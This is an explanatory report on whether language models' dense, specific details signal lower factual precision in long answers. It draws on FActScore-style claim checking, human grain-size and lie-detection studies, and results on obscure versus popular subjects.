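# Does denser specific detail mean lower factual precision in long language model answers?

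## What is being asked and how it is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that produce text on request. Many people now use them for reference, asking for a biography, a history or a summary of research and getting several paragraphs back. These answers are often full of exact dates, places, names and figures, some of which are false. When a person gives such exact details, listeners usually take them as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Researchers have gathered evidence on whether readers can infer the same from a model's long answer, mostly by checking model-written text claim by claim.

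Inferring accuracy from detail can fail in two ways. Detail may be unrelated to accuracy, because the model supplies it whether or not it knows the facts. Or detail may be a sign of error, in which case vaguer passages are more trustworthy. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a model writes: "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born on 24 July 1898 in Atchison, Kansas." (The example adapts one from Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*) The year should be 1897; the rest is right. A checker who had to mark the whole sentence true or false would mark it false, and one wrong digit would take everything else down with it. Researchers therefore split the text before they check it. This sentence makes four claims:

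- Amelia Earhart was American.
- Amelia Earhart was an aviator.
- Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1898.
- Amelia Earhart was born in Atchison, Kansas.

Each of these is an atomic fact, which *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. An atomic fact can be false, and "claim" means the same thing. Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic facts that a chosen source supports. The source supports three of the four facts in the Earhart sentence, so its precision is 75 per cent. Such mixed sentences are common. *FACTSCORE* reports an average of 4.4 atomic facts per ChatGPT sentence, and 40 per cent of sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports that splitting an answer into claims and checking each one is still the dominant way to score long answers.

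The definition judges claims against a source, often Wikipedia, rather than directly against the truth, so a correct claim that the source omits counts against the answer. This probably hurts fine detail most, since an encyclopedia article may give the year of a wedding but not the day. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, acknowledge the same problem with Wikidata, a public database of facts. If Wikidata records only a year, their scoring marks a correct full date as wrong. The measure is therefore slightly biased against detail, even when the model makes no mistakes.

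The score also depends on how finely one splits the text into claims. If a splitter separates "born on 24 July" from "born in 1898", the Earhart sentence contains five claims instead of four, and precision rises to 80 per cent with no change in the text. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran several splitting methods on the same set of model-written biographies. Counting only claims that the original sentences actually made, the average per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 depending on the method, and the precision scores also changed. Claim counts from studies that use different splitters are therefore not comparable.

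Coarse splitting can cause correct details to be marked wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that states France's population as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. If a splitter treats the sentence as one claim, a wrong year makes the population figure count as wrong too. Their method scores the core statement and each qualification separately.

Finally, precision does not measure how much an answer covers. A model can raise its precision by writing less, or by abstention, which means declining to answer or to make a particular claim for lack of knowledge. *FactCorrector* (2026) also measures recall, which is the number of supported facts divided by a target number, capped at 1. An answer with ten supported facts against a target of forty has a recall of 25 per cent, even if it contains no errors.

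### Three things called "detail"

A reader who calls an answer detailed may mean that it makes many claims, that it packs them tightly, or that each claim is specific. Detail density measures how tightly claims are packed, as the number of atomic facts per 100 words. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied averaged 34.7 facts in 154.5 words, a density of about 22. Specificity is how far a claim narrows the possibilities, so "born on 9 March 1941" is more specific than "born in the 1940s". Goren and colleagues measure specificity by estimating how many people in the world fit a claim. Fewer people fit "born in London" than "born in England".

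The three can move apart, as three true answers about Earhart show.

| Answer | Claims | Words | Claims per 100 words | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earhart was born on 24 July 1897 in Atchison. | 2 | 9 | 22 | High |
| Earhart was an American woman, a pilot and a writer. | 4 | 10 | 40 | Low |
| It may interest the reader to learn that Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, that the town of her birth was Atchison, and that she became a pilot. | 3 | 29 | 10 | High for the date and town |

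The second answer has twice as many claims as the first and nearly twice the density, but it fits many people. The third has more claims than the first but less than half the density. A finding that "more detail means more error" could hold for the number of claims, their density or their specificity without holding for the other two.

Factual precision gives a specific claim no more credit than a vague one. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a chain of claims about the astronaut Michael Collins, from his having been Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 down to his having been a pilot. Each earns the same credit if the source supports it. A model can therefore score well by making only the vaguest claims, or by repeating itself. Ten repetitions of the claim that Joe Biden is a human would earn a perfect score. *CORE* also reports that models trained to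 write obvious or repetitive text easily exceed 80 per cent precision while conveying no substantial knowledge.

Length is a poor measure of specificity. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) found that word count identified the more specific of two answer phrases, such as "San Diego" and "California", in 50.49 per cent of pairs, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Word count is a somewhat better guide for whole sentences, where longer ones tend to be more specific, but it is still unreliable. When Ellinger and Groh had two annotators judge which of two answers was more specific, word count matched their judgements fairly well (a kappa of 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

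Terms vary between papers. Ellinger and colleagues use "granularity" for roughly what this report calls specificity, and "sentence specificity" for the amount of description in a sentence. In their example, a sentence says that a skateboarder won the competition. Adding that he "set a new record" makes the sentence more specific but leaves "the skateboarder" as coarse a description as before.

### The exact claim and the vague one

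Anyone born on 9 March 1941 was born in 1941, and anyone born in 1941 was born in the 1940s. The exact claim entails the vaguer ones, so it can be true only if they are true too, and its probability cannot be higher than theirs:

P(9 March 1941) ≤ P(1941) ≤ P(1940s)

Suppose a speaker has a 90 per cent chance of naming the right decade. If the decade is right, the chance of naming the right year is 60 per cent, and if the year is right, the chance of naming the right day is 50 per cent. The speaker therefore has a 54 per cent chance of getting the year right and a 27 per cent chance of getting the full date right. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes precision in terms of possible worlds, the different ways things might be. A precise claim commits the speaker to a small set of these worlds, an imprecise claim commits the speaker to a larger set, and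 a refusal to answer rules out none.

The gap can be large. Ellinger and Groh asked Ministral 3 3B, a small language model, for the birth and death dates of prominent people. Only 38.36 per cent of its answers were right as given. When the researchers shortened every more exact date to just the year, 74.53 per cent were right. Some of that gain may come from people for whom the reference records only a year, but many of the wrong answers evidently had the right year and the wrong day.

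The inequality does not imply that detailed answers are less accurate than vague ones, because it compares two claims about the same birth, made from the same state of knowledge. A reader has to decide which claims to believe when some matters are described exactly and others vaguely. That decision depends on when the speaker chooses to be exact.

Suppose a careful speaker is asked when 100 people were born. For 60 of them she is sure of the date, gives it in full, and is right 57 times, or 95 per cent. For the other 40 she gives only a decade and is right 32 times, or 80 per cent. Her exact dates are more accurate than her decades, so a listener can sensibly trust them more. The inequality still holds, because if she had given only decades for the first 60, she would have been right at least 57 times.

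A second speaker with the same knowledge gives a full date for all 100 people. He is right on the same 57 and on hardly any of the rest. Because every answer includes an exact date, the exactness doesn't help the listener tell the 60 from the 40. A third speaker might talk in generalities about the people he knows well and give exact dates for the others to hide his ignorance. His detail would be a sign of error. All three patterns are logically possible, and only observation can show which one a given language model resembles.

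### How a model comes to write an exact date

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the text. Training on very large amounts of writing has shaped those probabilities, and in such writing a date very often follows the words "was born on". The model is therefore likely to write a date after those words whether its training text included this person's birthday a thousand times or never. The probability gathers on one date if the birthday appeared that often, and may spread over many if it never appeared. The model still picks one, and the reader can't see how the probability was spread.

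A language model uses about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the detail is precise or vague, and "9 March 1941" is at most a few tokens longer than "the 1940s". The model can therefore write a precise date without any extra research or checking. Some systems search the web or write out intermediate reasoning first, which gives the later steps more information to use, but they still generate the final answer token by token.

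Training may also push models towards exactness. Drawing on earlier work, Ellinger and Groh attribute false statements partly to common training and testing schemes, which reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They observe that these guesses are often highly specific. A model may give a day or a city when its predictions reliably support only a year or a country.

The usual word for the result is confabulation, which means producing specific, plausible content without the knowledge it implies. A model has knowledge in this sense if training has left it able to produce the correct answer dependably, not just by luck. Whether a claim is confabulated therefore depends on where it comes from, not on whether it is false. A confabulated month of birth will be right about one time in twelve. A model may also state a false date consistently because it learned a false association in training,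 which is an error but not confabulation, so low factual precision alone does not show that a model is confabulating.

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) uses a related term, "overcommitted", for a claim that the available evidence does not support at the level of detail given. The claim that Earhart was born "on 24 July 1898" is overcommitted, while "in the 1890s" would not have been.

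### Five comparisons

To say that detail predicts error is to compare some answers, or parts of answers, with others. The studies make five such comparisons.

- Between subjects: one model answers the same request about different people or things. What varies most is entity rarity, that is, how seldom the subject appears in the model's training text.
- Between early and late parts of one answer: the subject and the model stay the same, and the researcher asks whether precision changes as the text goes on.
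- Between short and long answers by one model: the researcher asks for more or less text about the same subject, which changes the number of claims and perhaps also their density.
- Between kinds of detail: within the same answers, dates, numbers and names stand against other words.
- Between models: one model habitually writes more claims, or more exact ones, than another. The two also differ in size, training and readiness to abstain, so detail is never the only difference.

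A relation can hold in one of these comparisons and reverse in another. Suppose model A is 90 per cent precise in short biographies and 80 per cent in long ones, while model B is 70 per cent precise in short ones and 60 per cent in long ones. If A writes long biographies by default and B writes short ones, a comparison of their usual output shows that the longer answers are more precise, at 80 per cent against 70. But asking either model for a long biography instead of a short one lowers its precision by 10 percentage points. Both results are correct, but a reader deciding whether to ask for a longer answer needs the second.

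The same difficulty arises in real data. Ellinger and colleagues asked six language models 16,689 short factual questions and scored the specificity of the answers from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more specific answers. Wrong answers were slightly more specific, averaging 66.0 against 69.6 for right ones. But the questions that the models got wrong also called for much more specific answers. The reference answers averaged 45.8 for those questions and 59.4 for the ones the models got right. Specific answers may have been wrong more often largely because questions that call for them are harder. If so, these data don't show whether the same model, on the same question, is less reliable when it gives more detail.

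## Why detail is a sign of truth in human testimony

People are bad at spotting lies. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite an estimate covering 24,483 people, who did only about four percentage points better than chance. This is partly because people watch for the wrong signs. Many believe that liars look away, for example, but research contradicts this. Richness in detail is one of the few signs that do seem to separate true accounts from false ones, so Verschuere and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they judged only how detailed an account was.

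### Judging an account by its detail

Most of the nine studies used a staged theft. Some students "stole" an exam and then claimed they had been doing ordinary things around campus. Others had actually done such things and described them. The judges read handwritten statements or transcripts, watched videos, or interviewed the students themselves. One study used German interviews about an errand to a bus stop, which the liars had never run.

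In the first four studies, some judges rated how truthful each account was, using any signs they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was or, in the first three studies, how easily someone could check it. A detailed account was defined as one that described people, places, actions, objects, events and times, and seemed complete, concrete or striking. This definition mixes the number of claims with their specificity, so we can't tell from the results which matters more.

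The researchers combined the second and third studies. Judges who could use any sign rated true statements 27.1 for truthfulness on average, on a scale from −100 to 100, and false ones 25.4. Judges who rated detail gave true statements an average of 36.7 and false ones 15.3. When the researchers used the average ratings to classify statements as true or false, they got 65 to 67 per cent right with the detail ratings and 50 to 52 per cent, about chance, with the truthfulness ratings.

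The method also worked in live interviews. Interviewers questioned 44 students about their last half hour, scored the detail in their answers from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They believed 91 per cent of the honest students and 33 per cent of the liars.

The last two studies tested whether people judge truth more accurately using detail alone or with other signs. In Study 8, one group rated detail and then decided whether each account was true. The other group also rated emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory before deciding. Judges who used detail alone were right 58.93 per cent of the time, against 54.26 per cent for those who used several signs. In Study 9 the figures were 66.41 and 59.14 per cent, but some of that difference may have come from a fixed cut-off of 6 out of 10, which only the detail-only group had.

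A later replication supports that suspicion. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 new participants. Judges who rated detail and used the cut-off were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for judges who used several signs and 62.4 per cent for judges who rated detail without the cut-off. Zickfeld and Elbæk count Study 9 as replicated and Study 8 as not. Even the Study 9 result is weak, since their data are only 1.23 times as likely if the two methods differ as if they don't. The replication mostly undermines the advice to ignore every sign except detail. All three groups rated detail and did far better than chance.

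Other limits matter more here. The researchers told the liars to lie, and little beyond course credit depended on the outcome. Verschuere and colleagues expect, but did not test, that more liars will add detail to seem credible when the stakes are higher, which would make detail a weaker sign of truth or even a sign of lying. The accounts also described recent personal experience, and the truth tellers were willing and able to give details. The researchers suggest that other signs may work better elsewhere, for instance in detecting fake news.

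### The risk of inventing checkable details

One reason liars give less detail, even though detail makes a story convincing, is that an investigator can check it. If a suspect says she paid for coffee by card at ten past two, the police can look for a record of the payment, but they can't check a claim that she sat and thought for a while.

In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014), 38 people wrote true or false accounts of a recent half hour. Liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers but as many uncheckable ones. Counting all details classified 63 per cent of the writers correctly, and counting only the checkable ones raised this to 79 per cent. The sample was small, but *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, pooled 20 studies with 1,532 participants and also found that truth tellers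 gave more checkable details, by an average of 0.42 standard deviations.

Warning people that someone will check their account may widen the gap in detail between truth tellers and liars, because truth tellers can respond by adding details and liars mostly cannot. In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher collected statements from 44 mock criminals and 43 innocent people, and warned half of them before they wrote. Among those warned, truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 1.14 standard deviations. In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated the warned condition with 72 people. They found the gap again, but in the preprint of their study it was 0.50 standard deviations, less than half the original size.

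### How honest people choose their level of detail

Honest people also vary how much detail they give. A witness to an accident might say that it happened at 5.17, between 5.00 and 5.30, or in the late afternoon. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, describe this as control over grain size, where a fine grain is exact and a coarse grain is vague. In the simplest version of their model, the witness starts with the most exact answer she can think of and tries wider ones until one passes her confidence threshold, perhaps 90 per cent.

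In an earlier study, people who had watched a film of a robbery were about 90 per cent accurate when they described it soon afterwards. Forty days later they made just as many statements and were still about 90 per cent accurate, which puzzled the psychologist who ran the study. The explanation was that their later statements were vaguer, because they had forgotten the particulars and had mostly stopped reporting them.

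Goldsmith and colleagues gave 40 students 40 questions with numerical answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. The students answered each question twice, once narrowly (for example, within two years) and once widely (within ten). Then they imagined testifying to a government committee as experts, and chose which of the two answers to submit. They chose the narrow one 41 per cent of the time. The narrow answer was right in 50 per cent of the cases where they chose it, but in only 21 per cent of the cases where they didn't, so they were evidently more exact about what they knew better.

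Yet a committee that heard only the submitted answers would have found the narrow ones less reliable, since half of them were right, compared with 67 per cent of the wide ones. These students were less careful than the speaker in the previous section, whose exact dates were right more often than her decades. But their narrow answers did show that they were close to the truth, because their wide answers to the same questions would have been right 88 per cent of the time. A listener can therefore reasonably infer from an exact answer that the speaker knows something about the subject, but may be wrong to accept the answer itself.

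Yaniv and Foster (1997) found a similar pattern in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, where 44 students chose how exactly to answer 42 general-knowledge questions. For a historical date, a student could mark a century, a decade or a single year. Excluding the coarsest option, which covered every possible answer, between 37 and 56 per cent of answers were right at each level of exactness, and the most exact answers did as well as any. If the students had answered every question at the most exact level, only about 5 per cent of their answers would have been right. They had roughly matched the width of their answers to how much they knew. Wider answers also tended to have midpoints further from the truth, with an average correlation of 0.82.

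People often risk being wrong to give a more precise answer, because a vague answer is of little use. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one experiment, respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They were told that the true figure was 159, and 90 per cent still preferred the first estimate, even though only the second included that figure.

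This pressure to be informative can lead honest speakers to give more detail than they can support. In a second experiment by Goldsmith and colleagues, students also stated how confident they were, and only 69 per cent of the narrow answers they called certain were right. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, found that people who know little about a question often give a more exact answer than their own confidence warrants, because an answer they were confident in would be too vague to be useful. They do this less when they are allowed to say "don't know".

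### Lost signals and reversed ones

How much a listener should infer from detail depends on how often the speaker gives it when they know the answer and how often when they don't. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the likelihood ratio of detail. To use it, a listener starts from the odds that the speaker knows and multiplies:

odds after hearing detail = odds before × likelihood ratio

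The table gives invented figures for the three kinds of speaker described in the previous section. Each speaker knows the answer to half of the questions, so the odds that a speaker knows a given answer start at 1 to 1.

| Speaker | Gives detail when they know | Gives detail when they don't | Likelihood ratio | Chance they know, after a detailed answer | Chance they know, after a vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
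| Careful | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Indiscriminate | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Bluffing | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% | 75% |

Detail from the careful speaker raises the odds that the answer is true to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent, while detail from the indiscriminate speaker leaves them at 1 to 1. A vague answer is a better sign of truth than a detailed one only when it comes from the bluffer, whose ratio is below 1.

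An indiscriminate speaker is easy to mistake for a bluffer, especially on subjects he knows little about, because most of his detailed answers there are guesses. Suppose he answers 1,000 questions and knows the answers to only 200. He gives detail on 190 of those and on 760 of the other 800, so four in five of his detailed answers are guesses. He also gives 50 vague answers, and he doesn't know the answer in 40 of those cases, which is the same proportion. A reader who kept only the vague answers would gain nothing. Researchers who collect false details, however many, cannot show that detail is a sign of error unless they also check how often vaguer answers are wrong.

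In the human experiments, detail was a sign of both honesty and knowledge. In the live interviews, 91 per cent of honest students passed as detailed, compared with 33 per cent of liars, a ratio of about 2.8. In the Berlin Wall experiment, the averages imply that students submitted about 62 per cent of their correct narrow answers and 31 per cent of their incorrect ones, a ratio of about 2.

### Honest mistakes and language models

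The lie-detection studies compare people who report what they did with people who hide it. A language model that writes a false birthday is closer to a third kind of speaker, an honest witness who confabulates without noticing. This analogy does not assume that the model believes what it writes.

Nahari and colleagues' explanation largely doesn't apply to a witness who is sincerely mistaken. A liar avoids naming the café because she knows she was never there. Someone who misremembers being there has no reason to avoid it, and a warning that the police will check would probably not make her any vaguer. Checkable detail is therefore weaker evidence from an honest witness than from a liar. The same is true of the dates and names in a biography written by a model, which are easy to check but may still be false. They help readers only if readers look them up and check the right thing. CREST, a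 British centre for research on security threats, warns interviewers that if someone places person A at an event, the fact that A exists doesn't prove that A was there. Similarly, a model can name a real university that the subject of a biography never attended.

That leaves the speaker's ability to judge their own knowledge and become vaguer when it runs out. The grain-size experiments are therefore a better guide to language models than the lie-detection ones. They also used general-knowledge questions, which are closer to what people ask models. The students judged their knowledge imperfectly, but well enough that the exactness of their answers was a sign of how much they knew. Whether models are also more exact when they know more has to be measured, and work on making uncertain claims less specific suggests that by default they often are not.

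A speaker who cannot tell what they know from what they are making up will be about equally exact in both cases, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. Confabulation alone would therefore make detail uninformative. Detail becomes a sign of error only if something also makes the speaker more exact when ignorant than when informed. A liar's wish to persuade could do that, but an honest witness has no such motive, so if detail is a sign of error in language models, it would need a different explanation.

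### Readers' confidence in longer answers

Readers who are used to people may keep trusting detail from a speaker whose detail is not evidence of truth. If they assume detail is four times as likely in a true answer as in a false one, when it is equally likely in both, they will be 80 per cent sure of answers that have a 50 per cent chance of being true.

The nearest experimental evidence concerns length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with no explanation, only a sentence of about nine words giving the answer and how sure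 the model was. The models generated their answers before the explanations, and the researchers spread the three lengths evenly across the questions, so length was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

Readers were nonetheless more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a reader would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference between the two. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, but readers never saw them. Longer explanations contain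 more reasoning as well as more particulars, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of exact names and dates. Most participants also lacked expert knowledge of the subjects.

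## Biographies of famous and obscure people: the FActScore study

In 2023 Min and colleagues had people check each claim in short biographies written by three systems. Researchers have since widely used and adapted their method. The systems are now several years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but two findings are relevant to the question of detail. Precision was much lower for obscure people than for famous ones, and lower towards the end of a biography than at the start.

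### How the score works

The study introduced FActScore, which is factual precision averaged over many answers. For a single answer y, the formula is:

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ I[C supports a], summed over every a in A

Here A is the list of atomic facts in the answer, |A| is the number of facts in it, and C is the source. I equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the requests it answers.

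FActScore is an average over answers, not facts, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model writes one biography with 10 facts, all supported by Wikipedia, and another with 40 facts, half of them supported. Its FActScore is 75 per cent, the average of 100 and 50, but Wikipedia supports only 30 of the 50 facts, or 60 per cent.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

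### Three systems and 183 people

The researchers sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They measured fame by the person's mentions in Wikipedia or the views of the person's page, whichever was larger. The lowest level was under 100 and the highest was 100,000 or more. This measure is only a proxy for entity rarity, meaning how rarely a person appears in a model's training text.

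Each system received the request "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT were language models from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a draft breakdown by InstructGPT. Freelance fact-checkers then compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. When two checkers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of the facts, depending on the system.

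Facts marked irrelevant often depended on an earlier unsupported fact. One biography said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in the television show *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, and the checker found no support for this. The checker therefore marked the true fact that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show as irrelevant. Irrelevant facts count against the score. The last two columns of the table show the scores recalculated from the study's averages under different rules.

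| System | Requests answered | FActScore | If refusals score 0 | Without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 42.5% | 42.3% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 85% |

PerplexityAI's score rose most when irrelevant facts were left out, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. It was the most accurate system under every scoring rule and also had the most facts per 100 words, with 27 compared with 22 for ChatGPT.

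FActScore leaves out requests that a model declines. ChatGPT declined 14 per cent, and scoring those as zero would halve its lead over InstructGPT, from about 16 points to 8. Neither rule is clearly right, since a refusal misinforms nobody but doesn't help either. Leaving refusals out does hide some of the evidence that detail provides about accuracy. A refusal is the least detailed answer possible, and if a model refuses mostly when it has little information about a person, then writing any biography at all is some evidence that it has more.

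### Lower precision for obscure people

ChatGPT's score fell from 80 per cent for the most famous people to 16 per cent for the most obscure. There were only about 37 people at each level of fame, and fewer after refusals, but the other two systems also did worse on obscure people. The score of PerplexityAI, which uses search, fell by half in relative terms, or by 64 per cent when the researchers scored whole sentences. Earlier studies of short factual questions had found that search made accuracy much less dependent on rarity, but it did not have the same effect for biographies.

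Newer models show the same pattern. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 model GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked the models about 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models, and grouped these subjects by their Wikipedia page views in 2024, from popular (such as the Yangtze) to obscure (such as the Pequonnock River). A program based on FActScore split each answer into claims and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives the English results for two of the models and leaves out a middle popularity group.

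| Subject and model | Claims per answer, popular | Claims per answer, obscure | Precision, popular | Precision, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, GPT-5 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 74% | 50% |
| Rivers, Llama 3 8B | 32.4 | 29.9 | 58% | 25% |
| Disasters, GPT-5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 88% | 63% |
| Disasters, Llama 3 8B | 28.3 | 26.7 | 72% | 43% |
| Cars, GPT-5 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 77% | 63% |
| Cars, Llama 3 8B | 34.0 | 31.4 | 53% | 32% |

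GPT-5's precision was 14 to 25 percentage points lower for obscure subjects than for popular ones. For the two small models, the difference was 21 to 34 points. These gaps are smaller than ChatGPT's 64 points, but the studies used different subjects and defined famous and obscure differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) is closer to the original design because it sorted biographies by Min and colleagues' levels of fame. It found that Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, was still unreliable on people in the rare and very rare categories.

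Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, measured a different property, which they call faithfulness. They had a model write a long answer, turned each claim into a short question, and asked the same model the question without showing it the answer. Faithfulness fell when the model's replies contradicted its original claim. They compared 50 people from the FActScore collection with 50 well-known topics in fields such as art and science. The gap was small for GPT-4o, which scored 0.927 for the people and 0.974 for the topics. Three smaller models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families scored about 0.7 for the people and more than 0.9 for the topics.

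Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because many of the people are little known. That is plausible, but biographies may also differ from other topics in ways unrelated to rarity. A model can also repeat the same false claim every time, so a faithful answer may still be inaccurate. Still, the result suggests that many claims in biographies of obscure people are confabulated, because the models contradicted them when asked again.

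GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these comparisons, so they don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 still have a gap of this size.

### Unsupported claims that are true

Some unsupported claims are true, which could exaggerate the effect of rarity if Wikipedia leaves out more about obscure people. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. In one of these, the baseball player Eric Hacker was named Pitcher of the Year instead of Pitcher of the Week. Wikipedia would probably have mentioned another seven if they were true. Of the other ten, five were matters of opinion and three were mistakes by the checkers.

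They also searched the whole web for evidence for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about people in the two lowest levels of fame. They found it for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. If 10 per cent of the unsupported claims about the most obscure people were true, ChatGPT's score for them would rise from 16 to about 24 per cent. With a sample of only 30, the share could plausibly be as high as 27 per cent, which would raise the score to 39 per cent, still less than half the score for the most famous people.

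The human checkers could consult any page of English Wikipedia. Min and colleagues also built a program to replace them, and it looks only at the subject's own page. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested how much this matters. Three annotators with full access to the internet judged 786 claims from biographies, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of three automatic methods:

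| Method | Evidence it uses | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% |
| SAFE | Google searches, five per claim by default | 84.48% |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page does not support the claim | 89.31% |

Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, searches for evidence more widely than FActScore, which relies on a single page about the person. In one of their examples, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marked this as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it. GPT-4o scored more than 90 per cent under BAFE on the same 183 people. That is far above ChatGPT's 58.3 per cent, but some of the difference comes from BAFE's wider search.

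A program that misjudges many individual claims can still produce a good average if its mistakes cancel out. For each of the three original systems, some version of Min and colleagues' program came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three. The version within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that measured precision depended heavily on the source used to check claims. They used web search to score biographies written by several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then checked the same claims against only the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, because the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Web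 search also missed evidence. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the scoring program's verdicts by hand. Where they agreed, the program was right about 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected.

Precision scores based on a single page are therefore often much too low. This exaggerates the effect of rarity if it lowers the scores of obscure subjects more than those of famous ones. Braslavski and colleagues provide a partial test, because they scored every answer again with Wikipedia search results added to the evidence. The gap between popular and obscure subjects shrank for every model and kind of subject. For GPT-5 on rivers, it shrank from 24 points to 13.

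But most of that change came from the popular rivers, whose score fell from 74 to 66 per cent. Extra evidence shouldn't make a supported claim unsupported, so mistakes by the program probably caused this fall. It reads only the five paragraphs it ranks as most relevant, and it may miss the right one when there are more pages to choose from. The score for obscure rivers is a better guide to how much thin pages lower the score, and it rose only from 50 to 53 per cent. It didn't rise by more than 6 points for any model or kind of subject, even when the researchers added pages that link to the subject.

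Thin pages therefore seem to exaggerate the rarity effect, but they don't seem to explain most of it. The test is limited because the researchers used only Wikipedia as evidence and left out subjects with very short pages, where the exaggeration would probably be greatest.

Checking claims separately can also make scores too high. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a Llama model's biography of Dick Hanley, an Olympic swimmer born in 1936. The biography said he died in 1970, which is when a football coach with the same name died. Wikipedia supports each claim about one Hanley or the other, so checking the claims one at a time gives the biography a score of 100 per cent. Braslavski and colleagues found that shared names are more common among less popular subjects, so this kind of error may inflate the scores for obscure people.

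### Whether models give less detail about obscure subjects

The rarity results compare subjects rather than levels of detail. Each model received the same request about different people or rivers, and its answers were less accurate for the obscure ones. If the model also said much less about them, a reader could still use the amount of detail as a guide to accuracy. Min and colleagues' average of 34.7 facts per ChatGPT biography combines famous and obscure people, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT gave fewer facts about the obscure ones. Braslavski and colleagues give separate averages for each group.

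The average number of claims hardly differs between popular and obscure subjects. GPT-5 averaged 30 claims about a popular river and 27 about an obscure one, and its counts for disasters and cars were almost equal. Across the three models and three kinds of subject, the number of claims was at most 9 per cent lower for obscure subjects, while precision was 18 to 57 per cent lower in relative terms. On these averages, GPT-5 makes about 8 unsupported claims about a popular river and about 14 about an obscure one.

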